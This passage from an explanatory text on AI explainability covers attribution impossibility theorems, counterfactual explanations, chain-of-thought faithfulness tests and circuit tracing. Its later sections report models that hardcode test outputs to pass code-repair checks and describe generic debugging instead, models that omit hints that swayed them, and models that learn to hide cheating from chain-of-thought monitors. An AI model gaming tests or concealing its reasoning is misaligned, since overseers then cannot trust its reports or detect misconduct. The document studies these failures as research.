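| v(∅) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| v({1}) and v({2}) | 5 | 6.25 |
| v({1,2}) | 10 | 10 |
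| φ₁ and φ₂ | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Output for (1,1) | 10 | 10 |
| Output if x₁ becomes 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Suppose x₁ records whether an applicant has a permanent contract, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 2. An applicant with the inputs (1,1) gets a loan and the explanation "3.75 for your contract, 3.75 for your savings". Without a permanent contract, she would be refused if the bank used f but still get the loan if it used g. The explanation is the same for both models, so she can't learn from it whether the contract was essential. Subtracting 3.75 from her score of 10 gives 6.25, which is not the score she would get from either model without the contract.

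Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result, which the journal PNAS published in 2024. It covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison cases such as the training data:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

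A method is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a comparison case to the case at hand and adds up how much each input contributes to the change in output along the way.

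Suppose a person wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if one input went up slightly, and all she has is the attribution. Her *specificity* is the chance that she recognises a rising model, and her *sensitivity* is the chance that she recognises a falling one, each measured on the model that is hardest for her. Tossing a coin would give her 0.5 for both. The theorem is that, for any rule she might use to read the attribution,

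specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so she has no guarantee of doing better than the coin. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours that she might want to tell apart, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

An example with one input shows why. Two models score people on income alone, with straight lines between the incomes in this table:

| Income (thousands of pounds) | 20 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 60 |
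|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 30 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 30 |
| Score from model B | 30 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 30 |

Half the comparison cases earn £20,000 and half earn £60,000. Both models give a score of 30 at each of these incomes, so the average baseline score is 30. For an applicant on £40,000, both models give income an attribution of 50 − 30 = 20. Yet a £2,000 raise would increase her score under A and reduce it under B. The attribution depends on the models' scores at £20,000 and £60,000, which may be unrelated to how the models behave near £40,000. If both models gave 50 at those two comparison incomes, the attribution would be 0, although the raise would still change her score by the same amount as before.

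The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for an input with more than a few distinct values, but yes-or-no inputs like those of f and g only illustrate the problem.
- Some of the comparison cases lie outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways near the case, and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

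This result is about the worst case, and training may rarely produce models as awkward as A and B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested simpler and more typical models. They show that in one very simple family of curves, with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then took 20 test cases and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to see how the output changed. Attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted this about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain *gradients*, which measure the slope of the output at the case itself, did much better than guessing on some of the table datasets.

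No method did better than guessing on the images. That result is harder to interpret because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel rarely affects what a picture shows. The results for tables are more relevant to loans and medical records.

People draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the *hazard ratio*, a measure of patients' survival. The income example shows why near-zero values don't justify that conclusion.

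Tests on formulas with known causes support the same conclusion, although accuracy varied between tools. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, generated random true-or-false formulas and calculated each input's degree of responsibility using Chockler and Halpern's measure. They checked whether explanation tools picked out the most responsible inputs. The hard cases were formulas in which making an input true can make the answer false, as in "exactly one of these is true". A standard implementation of Shapley values scored between 0.15 and 0.40 for accuracy on these, depending on the size of the formula. The researchers' own tool, B-ReX, scored between 0.34 and 0.78.

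B-ReX had an advantage because its makers built it to estimate the same measure they used to score the tools. Shapley values measure something different. For the formula "A or B" when both are true, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give each input a responsibility of one half, much like the two arsonists, while an earlier benchmark counted neither as relevant. A tool's score therefore depends partly on which account of causes the evaluators prefer.

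The impossibility theorem leaves several ways of learning about a model. If the model is itself a weighted sum, all the usual attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the change in question is small enough, the gradient is a reliable guide. And anyone who can run the model many times can simply test the question directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test with n random trials never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of

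1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials are enough to detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes about 20,000 trials to detect the effect more than 90 per cent of the time. A bank can easily run that many on its own model, but a refused applicant usually can't run any.

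### The smallest change that would have been enough

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of A and B, because it reports the result of a direct test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as a way to help people act on automated decisions, or contest them, without learning how the model works. Their method starts with a person's data x and searches for altered data x′ that would give a desired output y′:

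minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the target, and the second measures how far the altered data are from the real data. In practice, the program minimises the total, increases λ, and repeats both steps until the output is close enough to the target. The result should be the smallest change to the data that would have achieved this.

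Suppose a bank approves a loan if

income + 2 × years in job − 0.5 × debt ≥ 50

with money in thousands of pounds. An applicant earns 40, has been in her job for 2 years and owes 10. Her score is 40 + 4 − 5 = 39, which is 11 points short. All of these statements are true of the bank's model:

- An income of £51,000 would have been enough.
- Another 5.5 years in the job would have been enough.
- Clearing the debt would not have been enough, because it adds only 5 points.
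- Clearing the debt and earning £46,000 would have been enough.

To pick one of these, the bank needs a way to compare a pound with a year, and the distance d supplies it. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the *median absolute deviation*, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If that figure is £10,000 for income and four years for time in the job, an extra £11,000 of income is at a distance of 11/10 = 1.1 and an extra 5.5 years in the job is at 5.5/4 = 1.375. The income change is closer, so the bank will tell the applicant about her income. If the bank's data came from a town where people's time in their jobs varied twice as much, the extra years would be at a distance of about 0.69, and the bank would tell the same applicant, with the same score, that she should have stayed longer in her job.

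Wachter and colleagues saw large differences of this kind in their experiments. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a distance that ignored the different scales of the two marks, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. With the distance above, it returned an exam score of 34.9 and left the grade average unchanged.

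Whoever designs the search also decides which facts it may change. For the Black students in the sample, the nearest alternative profile with an average prediction had race changed to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. If a university had kept race fixed in the search, the explanation would probably have mentioned only exam scores. That explanation could also have been true, but it would have hidden the most important fact about the model, its dependence on race.

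Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals that take into account what the person can change, but they do not specify how to choose them. The bank will usually choose, and it may have reasons to prefer counterfactuals that sound fair or discourage an appeal. Even a full list would not show what caused a refusal, since Alice would get the same list from the Old Boys' Club Bank and its rival.

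The search can also miss the nearest alternative, which is why Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points. Access to the weights allows more exact answers. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses the fact that a network of max(0, ·) units applies a single weighted sum to all inputs that switch on the same units. The inputs therefore fall into regions with flat boundaries, and a program can work out the inequalities that define each one. The paper's program starts in the region that contains the person's data, moves through neighbouring regions until it finds one with a different decision, and reports the inequalities that separate the two. These rules describe the network itself, not a simplified copy. Listing all the regions would usually be impractical, since even 40 units have about 1.1 trillion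 on-off patterns, though far fewer occur in practice.

### Changes that bring other changes with them

Advice that is correct about a model can still fail when someone follows it. The loan applicant might get her £51,000 by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job would then drop to zero, her score would be 51 + 0 − 5 = 46, and the bank would refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such connections between variables. They argue that an accurate causal model of people's lives would be hard to build and explain. They say a person checking her file for errors doesn't need one, but accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might.

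Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, ask what can be known about a model's answers to "what if" questions when changing one feature also changes others. They call a type of model *causally interpretable* for such a question if any two models of that type that fit the same observed data, including the same predictions, must give the same answer. They prove that models that predict directly from an image never meet this condition for questions about changing a feature of what the image shows. Models that first identify named features, such as "smiling", and then predict from them do not meet it in general either.

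Their example is a model that rates faces as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. A photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones, and someone asks whether the model would still have rated him attractive if he had not smiled. The answer depends on whether his cheekbones would still have looked high. In the data, 60 per cent of people who smile have high cheekbones, and 30 per cent of people who don't. There are at least two ways to account for this:

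- How a person's cheekbones look with a smile is unrelated to how they look without one. The man's chance of still having high cheekbones is then 30 per cent, as for anyone else who isn't smiling.
- High cheekbones require a certain bone structure, which 60 per cent of people have. Among people with that structure, a smile always makes the cheekbones look high, and without a smile they look high half the time. The man must have this structure, so his chance is 50 per cent.

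Both accounts fit the data perfectly, because 50 per cent of 60 per cent is 30 per cent. More photographs of the same kind would not show which is correct, since they never show the same person both smiling and not smiling.

Hwang and colleagues also prove exactly which designs avoid the problem. Let W be the features that the question changes, ND(W) the features that W does not affect, and T the features that the model uses. The model can answer the question consistently if and only if

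T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

The model must not use anything that the change would alter as a side effect. For the question about smiling, it could use smiling itself, along with gender, age and hair colour, because a smile affects none of those three. It could not use the cheekbones, so it would lose some accuracy. In an experiment with artificial pictures of digits, where the researchers knew the right answers, the most accurate model used the digit, its colour and a bar whose presence depended on the digit. Estimates of what that model would predict if the digit were different were badly wrong. A model that used only the digit and its colour was less accurate, but the estimates of its predictions were correct.

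The bank can still change one entry and rerun its model, whatever kind of model it is. The difficulty is knowing which entries to change. Someone who had earned more might also have borrowed less, so if the model uses both income and debt, "what if she had earned more?" has no single answer unless the bank knows how income affects borrowing. The theorem shows that the answer cannot be found from observed data alone, but it allows the bank to combine an opaque model with that knowledge.

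### Which parts of a picture are enough

A counterfactual about an image is also hard to put into words, because its inputs are thousands of individually meaningless pixels. Researchers have often used *saliency maps* instead, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a check on these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods still produced very similar maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of these failures came from the pictures and tasks in the test more than from the methods. Passing the check is also a low standard. Plain gradients passed, because their maps changed, but they did no better than guessing in the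 image experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, replace the vague idea of highlighting parts of a picture with definitions based on Halpern's account of actual causes. Their program covers parts of a picture and checks whether the network still gives the same label. A set of pixels is *sufficient* if the network gives the original label when everything else is covered, and *necessary* if covering that set alone changes the label. In both cases, no smaller part of the set may meet the same condition. A set that is both sufficient and necessary is *complete*. The program needs no access to the network's weights and takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, a common network.

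Their examples show how much these sets can differ. ResNet50 labelled one photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small group of pixels was sufficient for the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger, complete set raised the confidence to about 0.76, higher than for the whole photograph, and covering that set changed the label to "toilet seat". The program had to include 82 per cent of the picture to return the confidence to exactly 0.6. Someone who saw only the sufficient pixels would not know how low the network's confidence was when it labelled them.

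In another photograph, of a ladybird, a small part of the picture was enough for the network to give the right label, but when the program uncovered a few more pixels, the network changed its answer to a young newt. So the first pixels are enough only while the rest of the picture stays covered. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a stricter kind of explanation, which has to hold under several ways of covering the rest.

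The choice of covering matters for the same reason as the choice of baseline in SHAP. A mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output for it may show little about how it handles ordinary photographs. A picture can also contain several sufficient sets. For example, if a photograph shows two ladybirds, either one might be enough to produce the same label. Looking inside the network does not automatically remove this ambiguity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that causal evidence about a model's internal parts may not identify a unique answer either.

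Kelly and Chockler do not claim that their explanations are easier for people to interpret than other explanations. A network can rely on any cue that reduced its errors in training, so the pixels that were sufficient for the label "ladybird" may not look like anything recognizable to the person who asked for the explanation.

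## Tests of whether written reasoning names the causes of the answer

A chain of thought is easier to read than a set of pixels because it consists of ordinary sentences. But it can leave out a cause of the answer, as when a model rejects Alice's application because of her gender and writes only about her credit record. Researchers look for such omissions by changing the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. They also change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

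### Adding a hint to the question

The most common test uses multiple-choice questions and has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the answer that the hint suggests.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

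The result is an acknowledgement rate:

rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If a hint makes a model change its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 75 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. The other 700 questions don't count, because the hint did not visibly change the answer. The reasoning therefore left out a cause of the answer on 225 of the 1,000 questions, not on three quarters of them.

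In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. They put cues in the prompts, such as suggested answers and worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks. When a cue pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer. According to Barez and colleagues, these arguments never mentioned the cue.

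Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write much longer chains of thought, by rewarding them for correct final answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these with six kinds of hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, as Young notes in *Lie to Me* (2026), so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that when a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

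Training a model to reason seems to make it mention hints more often. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. But Chen and colleagues measured only 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the details of the test.

### Twelve models and six hints

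The largest of these comparisons covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are available for download or through a shared service. Young gave each model 498 questions, 300 from a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five hints that added text to the question led models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times.

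| What the hint said | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data include an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

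The remaining hint moved the suggested answer to the first position without adding any text. It caused only 186 switches, which Young left out of the comparison.

Across the five text hints, the acknowledgement rate was 69.7 per cent. It ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. For example, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion weights, but they scored 81.0 and 56.3 per cent respectively.

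Young suggests that models mention stolen answers and grading tricks more often because their training encourages them to flag rule-breaking. This fits the results of an experiment by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If Young is right, a bank may learn little from a model's high rate of reporting suspicious hints about how often it would mention an applicant's name or address, which look ordinary on a form.

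The acknowledgement rate also doesn't measure how easily a hint sways the model. DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer in 41.2 per cent of its hinted runs and failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of those cases. Nemotron-Nano-9B switched in only 24.9 per cent but failed to acknowledge the hint in 39 per cent of them. Each model therefore switched without acknowledging the hint in roughly ten of every 100 hinted runs, although DeepSeek-R1 has the better acknowledgement rate.

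Some switches may not have been due to the hint. Young set the models' randomness to zero, but a model run by an outside service can still give different answers to the same question, and Young ran each question without a hint only once. Repeating the unhinted questions several times would show how often the answers change without a hint.

### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 per cent, is almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young gives three likely reasons: Young's hints were more explicit, the service may have run an updated version of the model, and the two studies used different criteria for what counts as an acknowledgement.

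The criteria for what counts as acknowledging a hint can by themselves change the results considerably. For the figures above, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint to reach its answer. Young also tried a method that accepted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. This raised the overall acknowledgement rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent.

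These results are compatible if the reasoning nearly always mentions the professor but often does not give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. For example, a model might write, "The professor says C, but let me work it out," then construct an argument for C that it would not have accepted without the hint. A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a reader would be misled about what caused the answer.

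The models' relative ranking changes between the two methods, although Young says it is stable. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first under the phrase method, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from third to ninth. Young compared the methods with each other and not with human judgements, so neither is an established standard.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a final answer may omit the hint only because it omits most of the reasoning.

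### Changing the reasoning itself

Hint tests show whether a known cause appears in the text, but not whether the text had any effect on the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this by editing the reasoning of Claude models. They used several kinds of edit:

- *Truncation* cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after two steps as after ten, the last eight made no difference.
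- *Inserted errors* replace a correct step with a wrong one. If the answer stays the same, the model did not rely on that step.
- *Paraphrase* rewrites the steps in different words with the same meaning. If the answer changes, the model may have relied on the exact wording, which could carry information that a human reader would miss.

The effect of these edits varied widely between tasks. In an example from Barez and colleagues, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12 leaves the answer unchanged.

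A network can also have several routes to the same answer, as in the example of the two arsonists' matches, and when researchers block one, another may take over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

Models sometimes depart from their written steps even when no one has edited those steps. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found mistakes in chains of thought that the models later corrected without saying so. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model wrongly calculates the longest side as 16 cm, then uses the correct length of 13 cm to get a perimeter of 30 cm. The written steps would give 33 cm, so part of the real calculation is missing from the text.

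Better performance with a chain of thought does not prove that the model uses the meaning of the words, because extra text gives a network more steps of computation regardless of what the text means. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that adding meaningless symbols, such as rows of dots, enabled models to solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after suitable training.

### Harder questions make the text matter more

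In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether the effect of the written steps depends on how hard the question is. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Sometimes the model continued as if the error were not there. Other times it pointed out the error and corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer.

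Their main experiment used Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, with 7,691 correct chains of thought and 21,238 altered continuations. The questions came from GSM8K (math word problems), MMLU (the exam questions Young also used) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Question set | Model's accuracy without changes | Error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
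| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder a set of questions was for the model, the more often an inserted error led to a wrong answer. This comparison was flawed because the errors in the word problems were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other sets were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore inserted false statements into the word problems, and 6.5 per cent of these errors led to a wrong answer. When they inserted wrong numbers into hard arithmetic problems from BBH, 64.5 per cent of the errors led to a wrong answer.

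In the statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for nearly all of the explained variation. However, the kind of error can also matter greatly, since false statements in the same hard arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer only 18.6 per cent of the time. To cause a wrong answer, an error has to interfere with the model's calculation.

The pattern also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, where the figures were 5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 per cent. Jia and Mu think this model's training gave it a habit of checking its own work.

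Two people independently checked 500 of the continuations and always agreed on whether an error had led to a wrong answer. In a random part of this sample, they found rates of 24 per cent for BBH, 15 per cent for MMLU and zero for GSM8K. The automatic labels gave 44 per cent for BBH and ranked the three benchmarks in the same order, but with larger differences between them.

Barez and colleagues object that a model may respond unpredictably to such edits because it would never have written the altered text itself. Jia and Mu partly answer this by showing that wrong answers tended to come with words taken from the inserted error, which suggests that the model was following it. They also point out that a model may receive wrong steps from outside sources, such as a search result or another program. But their experiments cover only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are very small by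 present standards.

On easy questions, the model may ignore one false step and still rely on the rest of its written reasoning. It could still see the question and the correct earlier steps, and after the error it could write new steps that led to the right answer. Jia and Mu say that a model might ignore the error and still have described its original computation accurately.

A model that follows an error inserted into its written reasoning may still leave out causes of its answer. Suppose a loan model writes "this applicant is high risk", and changing this to "low risk" changes the decision. The sentence affects the decision, but if the model wrote "high risk" because the applicant is a woman, the text leaves out her gender as a cause.

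### Measuring how information reaches the answer

A hint test can find only the influence that the researchers thought to insert. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a measure that would work for any question. They write P for the prompt, which is everything the model receives, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, information should travel from P to C to A. A shortcut goes directly from P to A. They set three requirements:

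- *Sufficiency* means that the reasoning largely determines the answer. In mathematical terms, the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- *Completeness* means that someone who has read the reasoning would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity* means that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

One way to estimate completeness and necessity is to hide either the prompt or the reasoning from the part of the computation that produces the answer. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* then measures how far the answer probabilities move from p to q:

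D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9 when the prompt and the reasoning are both visible. The probability falls to 0.5 with the prompt hidden, but only to 0.85 with the reasoning hidden. The divergences are 0.37 and 0.01, so the answer depends mostly on a direct path from the prompt. Another method uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each position in the text, then compares the total for the prompt with the total for the reasoning.

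Jia and colleagues checked these measures against a hint test with two models. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of switched answers and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the uncertainty and gradient measures. The divergence measure of necessity differed clearly between the models, but in the opposite direction from the hint test.

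This check is weak because it ranks only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The definition of completeness can also penalise honest reasoning. If a chain of thought ends with "so the largest of the four options is correct", a reader needs the prompt to know which option that is, even though nothing is hidden. Jia and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of what happens inside the model.

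### Training a model to disclose its shortcuts

Jia and colleagues also used the idea of information flow to change how models learn. In one experiment they rewarded a small model, Gemma 3 1B, for correct answers to arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a professor's guess that was right 75 per cent of the time, so the model could score about 75 per cent by copying it. Under ordinary training the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them.

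The researchers then tried four changes to the training procedure. All four made the reasoning mention the guess much more often, and the most successful also improved accuracy when the guess was wrong. It allowed only the positions in the chain of thought to contribute directly to changes in the weights, so that training would strengthen the path through the reasoning.

In a harder experiment, larger versions of Gemma 3 had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward when the repairs passed visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a list of the test inputs with the expected outputs. Nearly all their programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32 per cent passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the cheating and described general debugging instead. Three of the four changes made the list appear in the reasoning much more often,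 but the models kept cheating.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's answers. The model answers a question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A second language model, the *simulator*, reads the version with the hint and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts its answer to the other version. If the reasoning names the professor's opinion as the deciding factor, the simulator can predict a different answer without it. If the reasoning names an influence that did not exist, the prediction will be wrong. The training therefore discourages the model from making up influences as well as from omitting them.

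When the simulator predicts wrongly, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the influence, making up to ten attempts. The researchers then train the model on a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. This was five times as efficient as trial and error alone.

For the hint questions, Hase and Potts score the simulator with

score = √( share of real influences detected × share of cases without influence correctly cleared )

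Plain accuracy would be misleading. If a hint changes 16 per cent of the answers, a simulator that always predicts no change is right 84 per cent of the time but detects none of the changes, and this formula scores it zero. In experiments with models of up to 235 billion weights, the training improved the results by about 35 points. It worked better than describing the test to the model and asking it to be faithful. Larger models were no more faithful before the training, but they gained more from it.

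The simulator's accuracy improved much less, by only 2 points, for more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely one. These predictions were difficult because the researchers had chosen cases in which the simulator would have answered differently from the model. But the training also failed to carry over to hints *against* an answer. A model with a general ability to identify its influences should be able to report "the professor thinks it is not C" if it has learned to report "the professor thinks it is C". These results suggest that the model had mostly learned to disclose one kind of influence.

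### Whether chain of thought counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude from the earlier evidence that a chain of thought is not an explanation by itself and needs separate checks. They also claim that many researchers overlook this. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and found that in 21.7 per cent of them a method or a safety argument depends on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

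GPT-4o, a language model, classified the papers from excerpts. When a person classified 100 of them without seeing its labels, the two agreed to within one level on a five-level scale for 80 per cent. But the person rejected ten of the papers that GPT-4o had placed in the top two levels, which make up the 21.7 per cent. If the sample resembled the whole collection, GPT-4o would have placed about 22 papers in those levels, so the person would have rejected nearly half. The true share could then be closer to 12 per cent, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. Most of the rejected papers used chain of thought in their methods, for example as a training signal, without claiming anything about what it explains. The survey therefore supports the claim that some researchers rely on chain of thought for explanations, but 21.7 per cent is probably too high.

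Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2025 that hint tests overstate the problem, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at option C and find a good argument for it. That argument would then be a cause of the answer, even though the text wouldn't mention the opinion. So an unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the reasoning was invented, but the explanation may still be incomplete. If the model would have chosen B without the professor's opinion, someone who asks why it chose C needs to know about that opinion.

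The percentages do not support a general estimate of how often reasoning is unfaithful, since the figure for DeepSeek-R1 alone has ranged from 39 to 74.8 per cent. But under Young's stricter criterion, even the best of the 12 models failed to acknowledge the hint in about one switched answer in ten, and a reader cannot tell from the text which answers those are. The bank would therefore still have to change the entry for Alice's gender and run the model again.

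METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful, partly because on difficult tasks a model needs the written steps to reach its answer and so cannot easily leave them out. Jia and Mu's results suggest the same, although their models were small. Barez and colleagues accept that chain of thought is useful for monitoring, where a person or program reads it to detect misconduct such as cheating on a test. A monitor can succeed without a full explanation, as long as the text contains some sign of the misconduct.

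That sign may disappear if developers train against it. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. Research by Austin Meek and colleagues, which Young cites, found that model families also differ sharply in how easy their reasoning is to monitor. A model that appears faithful can still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors. Developers who rely on monitoring therefore need to test each new model. Even a good test result would not settle Alice's question, because a monitor that catches most misconduct across thousands of decisions can still miss the cause of hers.

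## Experiments that intervene inside the model

If a model's written reasoning omits the cause of Alice's refusal, someone with access to the weights can look for the cause inside the network. Researchers record the activity of the network's units while it processes a prompt and look for a pattern that seems to represent a concept, such as "Texas". Then they change the pattern and let the network finish. If they have understood the pattern correctly, the output should change as they predicted.

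Researchers have to change a pattern of internal activity to learn whether it affects the output, because a network can contain information that it does not use. Jia and Mu inserted errors into written reasoning and trained small programs called *probes* to read the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The probes predicted much better than chance whether the model would ignore an error, correct it or follow it. But when Jia and Mu pushed the activity along the direction a probe had found, the model's behaviour did not change reliably in any of 11,556 attempts at various layers and strengths. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. The probes had found signs of what the model would do, but mostly not causes that researchers could use to control it.

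### Building an attribution graph

Single units are hard to interpret because each one usually does several unrelated jobs. One likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method that looks for more meaningful parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method has five steps:

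1. Train a *replacement model* that imitates the network's ordinary units using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. Run a prompt through the original model and correct the replacement wherever it differs. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The replacement also copies the original's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between words, without explaining it.
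3. Draw an *attribution graph*, in which each point is a feature and each arrow shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. Remove the points and arrows that contribute little to the answer.
4. Label each feature by reading texts that activate it, and group similar features by hand.
5. Suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

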